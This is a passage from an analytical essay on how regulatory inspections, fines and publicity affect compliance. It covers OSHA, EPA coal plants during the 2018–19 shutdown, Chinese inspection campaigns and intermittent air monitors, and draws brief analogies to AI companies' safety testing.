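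Consider a group of plants with 100 violations between them at the first inspection. The second inspection would find between 52 and 72. If five years then passed without a visit, the number would rise to

52 × 1.15 ≈ 60 at the low end, or 72 × 1.15 ≈ 83 at the high end.

The plants would have lost between about a sixth and two-fifths of their improvement. Ko and colleagues thought this decay was slow enough for OSHA to wait more than two years between planned visits.

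Gray and Jones found a similar pattern in health inspections from 1972 to 1983, in which inspectors measured workers' exposure to dangerous substances. Citations and readings over the legal limit both fell with further inspections, and the first inspection had the strongest effect. The readings are useful evidence because they depend less on an inspector's opinion than many citations do. Weil found the same early drop in violations among makers of custom woodwork, but a much smaller one in construction.

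The drop in violations between first and second visits probably exaggerates the improvement. Mendeloff, Gray and colleagues point out in *The re-occurrence of violations in occupational safety and health administration inspections* that several earlier studies found OSHA was more likely to return to plants where it had found many violations. Part of the drop may therefore be a return to average after an unusually bad result. This pattern of return visits could also make the later decay look too slow, because if inspectors return soonest to the plants they trust least, the plants that go five years without a visit will tend to be the better ones.

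### Which violations come back

Particular hazards can return even when the total falls. For 91 OSHA standards that manufacturers often violate, Mendeloff and colleagues identified serious violations between 1992 and 2002 and followed each plant for ten years. For the median standard, inspectors cited the same violation again in 4.0 percent of later inspections.

Many of those later inspections had little chance of catching the problem. An inspector responding to a complaint usually looks only at its subject, and a specialist in chemical exposure may not examine machine guards. When the researchers counted only planned inspections by the right kind of specialist, the median rose to 7.6 percent.

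The true rate is probably higher still, because inspectors miss some violations. Mendeloff had earlier asked a panel of inspectors how likely they would have been to notice particular violations if they had visited the day before an accident. Their estimates were over 80 percent for unguarded machines but between 20 and 50 percent for most other violations. If inspectors notice only 20 to 50 percent of violations, a citation rate of 7.6 percent corresponds to a true rate of 15 to 38 percent. This is a rough calculation, but even at the upper end most plants were still following the rule they had once broken.

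The results only partly fit the expectation that one-off safety investments last better than recurring safety efforts. Inspectors cited plants again for excessive dust in 12.4 percent of later inspections, and for failing to inspect their power presses regularly in 11.2 percent. Controlling dust and inspecting presses both take continued effort. But the highest rate, 17.9 percent, was for the general rule on machine guards, even though a guard looks like a typical one-off investment.

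Part of the explanation is that the rule applies to every machine in the plant. If an inspector cites a plant for an unguarded saw and a later inspector cites it for an unguarded punch press, the second citation can count as a return of the same violation even if the saw has been guarded ever since. Missing guards are also among the easiest violations to see. The figure therefore suggests that a firm that has bought one guard still needs a routine for noticing when another machine lacks one, but it does not show that firms remove guards after the inspector leaves.

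The rate at which violations returned rose in the first few years, mostly because of health inspections, and was fairly stable for the rest of the ten years. This doesn't fit well with the idea that firms steadily let their standards slip. Inspectors may have contributed to the pattern, though, since they read a plant's file before they visit and know which violations to look for.

### Gaps between visits

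Like the California firms, the other firms in these studies still faced a regulator that could return at any time. The plants in the studies of repeated violations had at least one later visit, because researchers can observe a repeat violation only if an inspector returns and finds it.

A citation also gives a firm a reason to keep complying. For most of the period these studies cover, OSHA could treat a second violation of the same standard within three years as a "repeat", which carries a higher penalty. In 2008 it extended the period to five years. The extra penalty was often small. In the early 1980s, the average penalty was $365 for a repeat violation and $192 for a serious one, according to Gray and Jones. But the average for a wilful violation was over $4,000, and a firm that has already been cited will find it harder to plead ignorance.

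If firms complied mainly to avoid a repeat penalty, violations should have risen once that threat expired. Mendeloff and colleagues found fairly stable violation rates over ten years, which is some evidence against this explanation. But the general threat of inspection remained. If a plant kept its dust under control for five years without a visit, its managers may have come to value clean air, or they may have thought an inspector could come any day.

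## What inspections and penalties change at firms that were not inspected

A manager whose firm has not been inspected for five years can still learn about enforcement from what happens to other firms. A study of American paper mills and a study of American workplaces both found that this general deterrence can be large. The two studies give different explanations for why firms respond, which imply different outcomes if penalties stopped.

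### Fines at paper mills

*Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) followed 217 large pulp and paper mills from 1988 to 1996. The mills had to report every month how much of two common pollutants they released into the water, and regulators inspected each mill about once a year. In an average month, just over 2 percent of the mills exceeded their limits. The 23 state and federal authorities in the study recorded 423 violations but imposed only 24 fines, which averaged $48,000.

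Fining one mill reduced the chance that mills across the state would violate their limits over the following year by an estimated 64 percent, after allowing for the season, the state and each mill's own history. If 2 percent of mills would otherwise have been in violation each month, a fine would bring that down to about 0.7 percent. The fined mill improved only slightly more than the others, and the difference was not statistically significant. Formal warnings and orders without a fine had no detectable effect on any mill.

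These estimates depend on few events, since only eight of the authorities fined a mill. Fines also follow violations, so some of the fall could be a return to normal after a bad spell. That is probably not the main explanation, because bad spells at these mills faded within about three months and the average fine came more than five months after the violation.

The mills' self-reporting is a bigger worry, because managers might respond to a fine by hiding violations. Shimshack and Ward checked whether, in the year after a fine, mills reported more violations when an inspector was present, and found no significant difference. But their check would not detect a mill that cut its pollution only while the inspector was there.

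### How one fine can have a large effect

Shimshack and Ward think a fine deters other firms by changing the regulator's reputation. Managers do not know how likely the regulator is to punish a violation, so they judge by what it has done recently. In the study, regulators issued about one fine for every 18 violations. A manager who remembers the last 18 violations in the state will remember about one fine, and a second would double the manager's estimate of the chance of being fined. If the regulator already fined half of all violators, one more fine would hardly change the estimate. This suggests that an extra fine deters other firms most where fines are rare.

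Doubling the estimate would not quite be enough. In the earlier example of the expected-penalty model, the chance of violation was c/(m·f), so a 64 percent fall in violations requires the expected penalty to rise by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − 0.64) ≈ 2.8.

Managers may give extra weight to the latest fine, or they may fear bad publicity and a worse relationship with the regulator.

### OSHA's press releases

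The study of workplaces is about publicity. In 2009 OSHA's headquarters told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to a penalty above $40,000 in most regions or $45,000 in the rest. The offices sent these releases to local newspapers and trade publications. OSHA did not announce the cutoffs, so firms could not try to stay just below them.

Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the cutoff for a regression discontinuity, but compared the neighbours of the firms on either side of it instead of the firms themselves. OSHA's offices did not follow the rule strictly, and crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. Over the next three years, inspectors found 0.40 fewer violations per inspection at firms in the same sector within 5 kilometres. The effect of a press release is therefore about

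−0.40 ÷ 0.24 ≈ −1.7 violations per inspection,

a fall of 73 percent from an average of 2.3. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.4 fewer violations to more than the average firm had to begin with, so the true effect could be much smaller than 73 percent. The estimates for wider circles, from Johnson's online appendix, are smaller but more precise:

| Distance from the publicised firm | Fewer violations per inspection | Approximate reduction |
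|---|---|---|
| Within 5 km | 1.68 | 73% |
| Within 10 km | 0.84 | 37% |
| Within 25 km | 0.81 | 37% |
| Within 50 km | 0.66 | 30% |

An earlier version of the paper, Johnson (2017), found no effect on firms in other sectors at any distance. It also found that the neighbours of firms just above the cutoff had 47 percent fewer inspections triggered by deaths or multiple hospitalisations. That estimate is too large to take literally, because crossing the cutoff led to an extra press release only about a quarter of the time, so each release would have had to prevent more accidents than normally happened. The result is some evidence that workplaces became safer, but it doesn't reliably show by how much.

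Johnson's best-known claim is that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to match the effect of one press release. The 2017 version put the figure at 40 or more. Much of the difference seems to come from the radius used. The lower figure covers only firms within 5 kilometres, and each group of neighbours that close had about 20 inspections. In slides from 2022, Johnson estimated that firms within 50 kilometres improve 75 percent as much as they would if OSHA had inspected them, and a circle that size contains hundreds of inspected firms.

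The comparison includes only the effect of an ordinary inspection on the inspected firm, not any effect on neighbouring firms. OSHA would also still need inspectors, because each of these press releases reported an inspection that had ended in a large fine.

### The regulator's reputation or the firm's

Johnson thinks firms were protecting their own reputations, especially with workers, and doubts that they had come to see OSHA as tougher. In counties where unions were common, a press release reduced violations at firms within 10 kilometres by about 1.8 per inspection, but it had no effect where unions were rare. Publicity can also drive away customers. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy gives the example of a flavouring manufacturer that lost Starbucks as a customer a week after OSHA issued a press release about it.

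Another of Johnson's tests is less convincing. If managers read press releases to learn what OSHA was looking for, they should mainly fix the hazards that the releases described. Violations of the rules that the publicised firm had broken fell by 0.22 per inspection, as did violations of all other rules. But the first group was smaller to begin with, so its drop was about 25 percent, compared with about 15 percent for the second. Managers might also conclude from a press release that OSHA had become stricter about everything.

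The two explanations overlap because workers can report violations to the regulator. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, used the same cutoff and found that whistleblower tips rose by about 15 percent at nearby facilities in the same industry after a press release. The increase was larger when the release mentioned OSHA's whistleblowing programme or received news coverage. A manager may therefore be right to think that violations have become riskier after a press release about a neighbouring facility, even if OSHA has not changed its own plans.

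### What managers know about other firms' penalties

If general deterrence works by changing managers' estimates of risk, managers have to hear about the penalties. Thornton and colleagues tested this in their survey of 233 firms by describing a serious EPA case from 2000 in each firm's industry and area. Only 42 percent of the managers recognised it, although 89 percent could remember a fine against some other company.

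The managers' knowledge was also inaccurate. The median manager recalled eight fines anywhere in the country over the previous year or two, while Louisiana alone had fined 31 companies in a single year. Of the managers who guessed the size of the fine in the case described to them, 68 percent guessed about a tenth of the actual amount.

Knowing about penalties, fearing them and acting on them were also only weakly linked. Managers who thought a violator was likely to be caught and fined were no more likely than others to say they had ever acted on news of a penalty. But the odds of having acted rose by a factor of about 2.7 for each particular case a manager could describe, up to two. The most common action, taken by 57 percent, was to review the firm's existing environmental programme. About a third had installed new equipment.

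This fits the researchers' idea that firms mostly treat a penalty elsewhere as a reminder to check what they already mean to do. The survey also gives some support for reassurance, since 85 percent of managers thought the punishment in the case was reasonable, and most of those who objected thought it too lenient. But careful managers may be more likely both to remember cases and to check their own firms. The researchers also asked about current fears but about actions at any time in the past, so they would miss a manager who panicked after a fine years ago, fixed the problem and then relaxed.

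The survey conflicts less with the paper-mill study than it first seems to. The median manager already put the chance of detecting a serious violation at 70 percent, so news had limited room to raise it. The mills reported their own violations every month, so they were mainly unsure whether the regulator would punish them. On that question, survey respondents who could describe particular cases gave a higher chance that a detected violator would be fined.

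News of a penalty probably also spreads more easily in a small industry. In the paper-mill study, each authority had only about nine mills, so managers could hear of a fine without reading about it in a newspaper. The same might be true among the dozen or so companies that build frontier AI. Most of the firms Thornton and colleagues surveyed had fewer than 100 employees and belonged to larger, more scattered industries. Of the 40 EPA press releases the researchers checked, only ten had received wide coverage, generally for fines above $4 million or unusually long prison sentences.

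Even firms that hear the same news react differently depending on whether they think it applies to them. *Punish One, Teach A Hundred* (D'Acunto, Weber and Xie, 2023) examines Chinese companies after the authorities punished some state-owned firms for fraudulent loan guarantees. Other state-owned firms in the same place or industry cut their guarantees more than state-owned firms elsewhere or private firms nearby did, although all had the same information. The reaction was stronger where the chief executive had more reason to worry about their career.

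### Hygiene grades in restaurant windows

Regulators can also publicise the results of every inspection, as Los Angeles County did in 1998 when it introduced hygiene grade cards for restaurants to display in their windows. This tests whether publicity makes inspections more effective, not general deterrence in the strict sense, because inspectors visit every restaurant. For years it was one of the field's most cited successes.

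*The Effects of Information on Product Quality* (Leslie and Jin, 2003) reported that inspection scores rose, customers became more sensitive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for foodborne illnesses fell by about 20 percent. According to the Transparency Policy Project, the share of restaurants with an A grade rose from 58 percent at the start to 83 percent by 2003.

The hospital result has not held up. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2018) extended the hospital data from five years to 26 in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. They found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had hit the south of the state in the years before the grade cards appeared. Illnesses then fell sharply across Southern California in 1998, including in counties that had not introduced the cards. When the researchers applied the original method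 to those counties, they estimated almost the same effect that had been attributed to the cards.

Ho and colleagues did not retest the other two findings, so the cards may still have improved kitchens. However, the scores are weaker evidence of safety than hospital records would have been, because inspectors may mark more generously when they know the grade will hang in the window. The cards also required many inspectors. Restaurants received two or three unannounced inspections a year, and the county did about 75,000 in 2003.

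### How quickly a reputation for enforcement runs down

In Shimshack and Ward's account, a regulator has to keep punishing violators to keep its reputation. Each unpunished violation lowers managers' estimate of the risk of punishment, and managers who think the regulator may be changing pay most attention to recent events. The 64 percent reduction in violations after a fine shrank to about 27 percent in the second year, when it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. If it kept shrinking at the same rate, it would be about 11 percent in the third year. The effect of an extra inspection without a fine faded faster, and in the second year was only a sixth as large as in the first.

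The press releases seem to have had a longer effect. Johnson found fewer violations at neighbouring firms throughout the three years after a penalty, and the effect did not clearly fade. But OSHA kept issuing press releases about other firms during that time, which may have reminded employers of the threat. The Trump administration discontinued the policy in 2017, according to Insurance Journal's *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (2020). Johnson's data end four years before that.

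Both studies measure how long the effect of one penalty lasts while the regulator is still active. The general belief that regulators punish violators probably lasts longer. Thornton and colleagues surveyed firms more than 25 years after serious environmental enforcement began in the United States, and they think many firms had come to take enforcement for granted.

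## What happened when inspections were suspended or cut

A budget dispute shut down much of the US government on 22 December 2018. The EPA had enough money for one more week, then sent nearly all its staff home from 29 December to 27 January, so coal plants could be fairly sure that no federal pollution inspector would visit during that time. Zhang, Li and Khanna (2025), in *Monitoring and Enforcement and Environmental Compliance*, used these 30 days to study how coal plants respond when the threat of inspection falls for reasons unrelated to their own conduct.

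### Coal plants during the 2018–19 shutdown

About 95 percent of the EPA's employees, including nearly all of its roughly 600 pollution inspectors, stopped work during the government shutdown, according to Zhang, Li and Khanna's *Coal plants emitted more pollution during the last government shutdown* (2025), a summary for general readers. The furlough affected every plant in the country, so the researchers had no unaffected plants for comparison. Instead, they compared 204 plants with their own records from the same dates in the previous five winters. They measured how pollution changed between the autumn and the furlough dates, subtracted the usual change for that time of year, and adjusted for the weather and each plant's electricity output.

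The researchers looked at three pollutants. Sensors in the smokestacks continuously record sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, and they kept running during the shutdown. No such sensors measured particulates, the fine particles in smoke that harm the lungs. Regulators relied on site visits and samples collected by hand, so the researchers used NASA satellite readings of how much sunlight particles in the air block.

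This haze was 15 to 20 percent thicker than expected within 3 kilometres of the plants during the furlough. In the eight weeks after the inspectors came back, Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference from earlier winters. Sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides did not rise detectably at any point.

The researchers inferred by elimination that the plants had probably turned their pollution controls down or off. Switching to a different grade of coal would have changed the plants' carbon dioxide emissions, and using less efficient boilers would have produced less electricity from the same heat. The researchers found neither change. Most plants remove particles with an electrostatic precipitator, which charges the particles so that they stick to metal plates. Operators can turn it down or off, which saves electricity that the plant can sell.

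Nobody observed operators doing this, and the data don't show how many did. A working precipitator typically removes more than 99 percent of the particles, so switching one off would multiply a plant's particle emissions many times over. The 15 to 20 percent figure is the average increase in haze around the plants, and that haze also contains particles from traffic and other sources. Most plants may have used their precipitators slightly less, or a few may have switched theirs off for weeks while the rest made no change.

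### How far to trust the shutdown result

The best reason to think that the lack of inspections caused the rise is that, of the three pollutants, only the one without a continuous record rose. All three come from the same boilers, and a plant has to pay every day to limit any of them. If the plants had just burned more coal, all three would probably have risen.

The contrast would be more convincing if the researchers had measured all three pollutants the same way. They measured the two gases in the smokestack and the particles by satellite, so haze from an unrelated source could have raised only the particle readings. Clouds and snow also hid the plants so often that satellite readings exist for only about 18 percent of the plant-days in the shutdown winter. Zhang and colleagues assume the gaps were random.

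The estimates are also imprecise. The standard errors in the 2020 draft imply a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 2 to 29 percent for the increase in haze. The intervals for the other pollutants, calculated the same way, include increases of up to about 11 percent in sulphur dioxide and 5 percent in nitrogen oxides.

The researchers checked for false positives by pretending that the furlough had started on various dates earlier in the winter, and found no significant change after any of them. But they acknowledge that they could not rule out some other nationwide event that began and ended with the furlough. A comparison with haze readings from places far from any coal plant would have helped, but the draft doesn't include one.

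Another difficulty is that federal inspectors do very little of the checking. State and local agencies carried out about 98.5 percent of all checks on compliance with air pollution rules in fiscal years 2016 to 2020, according to *Total National Reported Clean Air Act Compliance-Monitoring Activities Decreased Slightly* (2021), a report by the EPA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General. The shutdown did not close those agencies. Either plant managers fear federal inspectors much more than their share of the checks suggests, or something else caused part of the rise.

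The first explanation is plausible, since many state checks are paperwork reviews and a federal case can be more serious. The study is good evidence that some plants cut their safety effort almost immediately, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Researchers could repeat the test using the longer government shutdown in the autumn of 2025.

### When the inspectors left Chinese cities

China's government first increased inspections sharply, rather than cutting them, and then withdrew the inspectors. Between December 2015 and late 2017, central government teams visited all 31 provincial-level regions of mainland China, staying about five weeks in each. They made unannounced visits to firms and set up hotlines for complaints. During the campaign, authorities punished more than 29,000 companies, fined them a total of 1.4 billion yuan (about $224 million) and detained 1,527 people.

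In *Crackdowns in Hierarchies*, Karplus and Wu (2020) studied readings from air monitors near 973 coal plants. The central government chose the order of inspections for reasons unrelated to pollution and generally kept it secret until a few days before inspectors arrived. Karplus and Wu could therefore compare plants in cities where inspectors had arrived with similar plants in cities they had not yet reached.

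In their later estimates, sulphur dioxide was 25 to 52 percent lower during the inspections, and 54 to 62 percent of that improvement disappeared afterwards. A concentration near a plant that had fallen from 100 to 60, for example, would have risen back to between 82 and 85. The 2020 version had found a complete return to earlier levels within two to three months. The later figures are more encouraging because they imply that around 40 percent of the improvement lasted, although part of this may reflect some plants producing less electricity.

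Most of the plants' response probably came from scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from the exhaust. Running a scrubber costs a quarter of a generator's profit margin, according to one estimate that Karplus and Wu cite. A plant that already has one can cut its emissions quickly by running it when inspectors arrive, and save a lot of money by switching it off when they leave.

*Crackdowns in Hierarchies* (Karplus and Wu 2019), an earlier version of the paper, considered whether managers simply didn't know how to reduce pollution. If so, the inspectors could have taught them, and the improvement should have lasted. The rebound suggests that managers already knew what to do but had too little reason to do it. Plants that drew citizen complaints cut pollution more during the inspections, but their pollution also returned to its old level faster.

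The Chinese rebound also shows that measurement alone is not enough to keep pollution down. Automatic monitors measured air pollution near these plants throughout, and the central government could see the readings. In the American shutdown, continuous measurement appears to have kept sulphur dioxide down even without inspectors. One likely difference is that American plants expected to pay for any excess emissions that the smokestack sensors recorded. In China, pollution rose fastest at centrally owned plants, which city regulators had little power to punish.

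Other studies of the same campaign disagree about sulphur dioxide. Feng, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Campaign-style governance of air pollution in China?*, found that air quality stayed better after the first round of inspections, mainly for sulphur dioxide and coarser particles. *Does the “Miracle Drug” of Environmental Governance Really Improve Air Quality?* found no significant fall in sulphur dioxide, although particles and carbon monoxide did fall. Both studies examined overall air quality, which includes pollution from traffic, homes and other industries, so Karplus and Wu's study is a better guide to how power plants behaved. However, their monitors measured the air near each plant, not its exhaust.

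### Air monitors that run one day in six

Polluters can also respond to much shorter gaps in monitoring. The EPA uses outdoor monitors to decide whether each county's air meets national limits. Many run only one day in six because daily sampling costs about twice as much. The EPA publishes the dates a year ahead. If a county breaks the limits, its factories face stricter rules and the state can lose federal money for roads.

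In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) compared satellite readings around these monitors on days when they were running and days when they were off, from 2001 to 2013. Particle pollution was 1.6 percent lower on monitored days. The gap was more than 7 percent when a county's recent pollution had been close to the legal limit, and almost zero when its air had been clean. The gap disappeared after a monitor was retired, and Zou found none at sites that measured every day.

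Pollution is very unlikely to follow a six-day cycle naturally, so this is strong evidence that someone was responding to the monitoring schedule, but weaker evidence that firms were. Zou found that cities were 10 percent more likely to issue a public air-quality warning on a monitored day. These warnings ask both residents and businesses to pollute less, so local governments may have caused part of the gap. The average effect was small and concentrated in places at real risk of breaking the limit.

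The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA’s Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) looked for similar gaps at 1,187 sites between 2014 and 2020. Particle pollution was about 9 percent higher on days when monitors on a one-day-in-three schedule were off. The result for the one-day-in-six schedule was inconclusive, so the report neither confirms nor contradicts Zou's main finding.

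Monitors that were supposed to run every day also missed some days, and pollution was about 4 percent higher on those days. Firms could not have predicted these gaps from the published calendar. The report suggests that state or local agencies might switch monitors off when they expect bad air, to avoid recording violations. Monitors might also break down more often in smoke or extreme heat, which would produce the same pattern without any cheating.

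The watchdog then checked sites individually and found that air quality was significantly worse on unmonitored days at 36 percent of sites with intermittent schedules, compared with 4 percent of sites with daily schedules. It said the results did not indicate malicious behaviour at any specific site. The EPA has since agreed to stop publicising the schedule and to screen for suspicious gaps.

### The EPA's enforcement pause in 2020

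On 26 March 2020, the EPA announced that it did not expect to penalise firms for missing routine monitoring, testing or reporting if it agreed that COVID-19 was the reason. The policy lasted until the end of August and mainly removed the penalties for failing to measure pollution. Firms still had to stay within their pollution limits, and unlike the shutdown, the policy did not send inspectors home.

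Firms carried out 40 percent fewer smokestack tests in March and April 2020 than in the same months of 2019, according to Grist's *The EPA cut back enforcement during COVID*. More than 16,500 facilities failed to submit required water-quality reports, although only 325 had told the EPA they would be unable to. These figures show that an internal safety process weakened, but they don't measure how much firms polluted. They also don't separate firms that took advantage of the policy from firms whose testing staff were ill or could not travel.

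Persico and Johnson (2020), in *Deregulation in a Time of Pandemic*, tried to measure the pollution itself. They compared counties with at least six industrial sites on an EPA register of toxic emissions to counties with one to five. If firms were exploiting the policy, pollution should have risen more in the first group. In the final version of the study, *The effects of increased pollution on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, they estimated that it rose by 11.8 percent relative to the second.

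The pandemic makes this hard to interpret. Driving and industrial production both changed suddenly in March 2020, and probably by different amounts in industrial and rural counties. Persico and Johnson allowed for travel, using mobile phone data, and for stay-at-home orders, but neither directly measures what factories were doing.

Reviewers at the first journal to consider the study suggested that sick workers had made it harder for plants to control pollution. Persico then excluded counties that had COVID-19 cases before the policy began and got similar results. This only partly answers the objection, because workers in the remaining counties could have fallen ill or stayed at home later. Persico also found that the two groups of counties had not diverged in March of the previous three years, and that the counties where pollution rose had more facilities with a record of serious violations.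 Both findings make the enforcement explanation more likely.

The EPA rejected the claim that its policy was to blame. A spokesperson told Grist that the research offered "no support" for it, and that the agency had opened more than 100 criminal and 460 civil cases between mid-March and the end of July. Andrew Wheeler, who led the agency, said the policy "did not allow for any increase in emissions at all" (Reilly, *Study of emissions and virus deaths implicates EPA policy*, 2020). That is true of the policy's terms, but a firm that does not have to measure its emissions is less likely to be caught exceeding its limits.

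The EPA's watchdog found that the national total of air pollution checks fell only slightly in fiscal year 2020. This does not settle the dispute, because more than five months of that fiscal year came before the pandemic, and agencies replaced some site visits with remote reviews. The change also varied widely by place. At large polluters, it ranged from an 88 percent fall in one state or territory to a 234 percent rise in another. A study of whether pollution rose most where checks fell most could be more informative than the comparison between industrial and less industrial counties.

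The 2020 pause is therefore much weaker evidence than the shutdown. It is consistent with firms polluting more when enforcement weakens, but the pandemic changed too many other things to isolate the pause's effect.

### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

The American government has since reduced its capacity to inspect, and these reductions may last much longer. Inklebarger (2026), in *Trump purge at FDA and USDA triggers food safety ‘brain drain’*, reported that the Trump administration had cut nearly 250,000 federal jobs, including staff at both main food safety agencies. Henderson, in *A 2025 Timeline of U.S. Federal Food Safety Changes*, lists firings, restructurings and programme cuts at these agencies and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Zhang and colleagues report that staffing at the EPA has also fallen significantly since January 2025.

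The best-documented effect is a fall in inspections of foreign food plants. Waldman and Roberts (2025) analysed federal data for *Foreign Food Safety Inspections Hit Historic Low After Trump Cuts* and found that FDA inspections abroad had fallen to their lowest level since 2011, excluding the pandemic. About two dozen current and former FDA officials blamed the staff cuts. Inspectors had recently found workers in Indonesia carrying dough in soiled buckets and a Chinese plant moving crawfish along stained conveyor belts. These are examples of what the FDA could miss if it inspects less, but they don't show whether hygiene has got worse since the cuts.

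In the summer of 2026, the United States had a large outbreak of illness from *Cyclospora*, a parasite that people usually catch from contaminated fruit, vegetables or herbs. CBS News, in *How Trump admin cuts have compromised food safety*, reported more than 11,000 cases in 41 states since May and linked the outbreak to cuts at the FDA and CDC. The timing suggests a connection but is weak evidence that the cuts caused the outbreak. Rogelberg (2026), in *Cyclospora outbreaks expose a U.S. food safety system that’s been crumbling*, found weaknesses in food safety that began decades before the cuts. Contamination can also begin on a farm that no FDA inspector would have visited even without the cuts.

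To show that the cuts contributed, researchers would need to trace the contamination to particular growers or plants and find that they had become less careful as inspections fell. Cuts to disease surveillance could make this harder, because with fewer investigators, officials may find the sources of fewer outbreaks. They may also count fewer cases in future years even if just as many people fall ill.

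The FDA's earlier pause in routine inspections during the pandemic is not a good test either. People ate out less in 2020 and often avoided doctors, so recorded food poisoning could have fallen even if food plants had become less careful. Swabbing the same plants for bacteria before and after a pause would be a better test.

A change in who inspects could provide clearer evidence. CBS News' *FDA making plans to end its routine food safety inspections, sources say* described a plan to leave routine food inspections to state and local authorities. If states took over at different times and inspected at different rates, researchers could compare contamination in their food plants. The plan might not remove the threat of inspection, because state inspectors might visit as often and look as closely.

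The EPA has been changing its rules as well as losing staff, which will make pollution data after 2025 harder to interpret. *Implications of year 1 Trump Administration policies for Americans’ lung health* lists proposals to weaken limits on fine particles and mercury, among others. A plant that pollutes more may be breaking an old rule that nobody enforces or complying with a new one that allows more pollution. To separate the two, a study would need to look at limits that had stayed the same.

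Fewer OSHA inspections could make the published injury figures look better, because fewer firms would have to correct incomplete injury logs. The Labor Department's 2025 expansion of a program that exempts firms from routine OSHA inspections raises the same problem. Workers' compensation claims would be a better measure, as they were in the California study.

Johnson, Levine and Toffel estimate that each OSHA inspection prevents 2.4 serious injuries over five years. As a rough projection, 1,000 fewer inspections of the workplaces with the highest injury rates would therefore lead to about 2,400 more serious injuries over that period. This covers only the lost inspections, and the total could be higher if employers elsewhere also concluded that inspections had become unlikely.

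### Daily effort and lasting equipment

The evidence from the shutdown, the Chinese inspections and the monitors that run one day in six suggests that recurring safety effort can fall within days or months when firms expect less scrutiny. But OSHA violations rose by only about 15 percent over five years without a visit. One possible explanation is that recurring effort disappears quickly, while the effects of one-off safety investments fade over years.

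The first half of this conclusion has reasonable support. A plant can turn off a precipitator in minutes, save money the same day and turn it back on before inspectors return. Removing a machine guard would save it nothing, although workers sometimes remove guards that slow them down.

However, the fast and slow cases differ in how predictable inspections were, as well as in the kind of safety measure. The power plants knew that federal inspectors had stopped work, and the counties with intermittent monitors knew the exact dates of measurement. The OSHA plants had gone a long time without a visit but could still have been inspected any day. Their slower decline may therefore have more to do with the remaining threat of inspection than with the durability of guards and other equipment.

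The OSHA evidence gives some reason to favour that explanation. Many of the plants that inspectors had cited under the dust or power-press rules seem to have spent years keeping up the recurring work those rules require, while an inspection remained possible.

The shutdown also shows why the distinction between investment and effort can be misleading. A precipitator is a one-off investment, and the plants still had theirs throughout the furlough, but it protects people only while the plant pays to run it. Similarly, the tools an AI company builds to test its models protect the public only if the company uses them on each new model and acts on the results.

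There is much less evidence that the benefits of one-off investments fade over years. This is plausible because equipment wears out and a firm that expects no inspections has less reason to replace it. But a 30-day furlough is far too short to show such a decline, and the OSHA studies did not follow firms after the threat of inspection ended.

### A long gap and a missing threat

The standard model of safety effort explains why a long gap between visits can do less damage than a short suspension. Suppose that an inspector visits a plant at random about once every two years and would fine it $1 million for running without its precipitator. The chance of a visit in any given month is about 1 in 24, so the expected fine for switching off the precipitator for a month is

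$1,000,000 ÷ 24 ≈ $42,000.

A plant that could save $30,000 by switching off its precipitator will leave it on if the expected fine is higher than that. Even five years after the last inspection, this holds as long as the manager still believes that the chance of a visit is 1 in 24. When inspectors are furloughed, the expected fine falls to zero, and the plant can save the $30,000 by switching the precipitator off.

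A permanent cut falls between the two. The EPA carried out 33 percent fewer inspections in fiscal year 2018 than in 2007, according to Bloomberg Government's *Relaxed EPA Enforcement Threatens Mission, Agency Watchdog Says*. A cut of that size would reduce the expected fine in this example to about $28,000, just below the $30,000 saving. The plant would then switch off its precipitator, even though inspectors still came about once every three years. A plant that could save only $20,000 would leave it on. A partial cut may therefore have no effect on some firms and a large effect on others, depending on what safety costs them.

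The shutdown was also on the news every day, so managers knew at once that the threat of inspection had gone. Without that publicity, a manager whose plant has gone five years without a visit may need years to work out whether the regulator has stopped coming or the plant has been missed by chance.

The effect of the shutdown could be smaller or larger than the effect of ending inspections for good. Managers knew that the inspectors would return, so they had little reason to dismiss their environmental staff or let equipment decay. If inspections ended permanently, they might do both. But neighbours, insurers and courts had only 30 days to react. Over several years, they might discover the extra pollution and make firms pay for it.

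A suspension also matters less if inspectors can find out later what happened while they were away. If a plant released too much sulphur dioxide in January 2019, its smokestack data would have shown it, and the EPA could have acted in February. Extra particles left no such record at the plant, so returning inspectors would have had little chance of proving that the plant had turned off its precipitator.

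## Whether internal safety programmes work when nobody checks them

Pollution and injury records measure the results of a firm's safety work, but they are weak evidence about its internal safety processes. A plant may abandon its self-audits years before anyone gets hurt, or keep holding them without making anyone safer. To study whether firms follow through on these processes, researchers have compared firms that adopted them with similar firms that did not.

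### Plants that promised to audit themselves

The most direct test is by Short and Toffel, who studied American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Some plants had disclosed a violation to the EPA under its Audit Policy and promised to keep auditing themselves. Short and Toffel matched these plants with similar ones that had made no such promise, and compared how often later inspections found no violations in each group.

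After the promise, plants clearly improved where regulators were watching closely. Among plants that inspectors had visited at least twice in the previous two years, the odds of a clean inspection rose 2.8-fold. That would raise a plant's share of clean inspections from 50 percent to about 74 percent, or from 80 percent to about 92 percent. Among plants with fewer visits, the odds rose 1.8-fold, but this increase was not statistically significant.

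The study gives better evidence that audits work under close scrutiny than that they fail without it. The 1.8-fold rise at the less inspected plants is a large improvement if it is real. Because the result is not significant, the data are also consistent with no improvement, but they do not show that promises had no effect. A hypothetical confidence interval of 0.9 to 3.6, for example, would include both 1, which means no change, and 2.8, the estimate for the closely watched plants. Plants with few inspections also provide few results to count, so their estimate is probably less precise.

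Even the less inspected plants had some inspections. Short and Toffel measured success by inspection results, so they had no measure of success for plants that inspectors never visited.

They also found that the longer a plant had gone without an inspection, the more likely the next one was to be clean. Inspectors return sooner to violators, so the plants with long gaps tend to be the better ones. This bias, which also affects the OSHA data, explains the result better than the idea that plants improve when regulators leave them alone.

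Part of the improvement may have come from repairs rather than continued auditing. To earn their discount, these plants also had to correct the violation they had disclosed, and that one repair could explain a clean inspection the following year.

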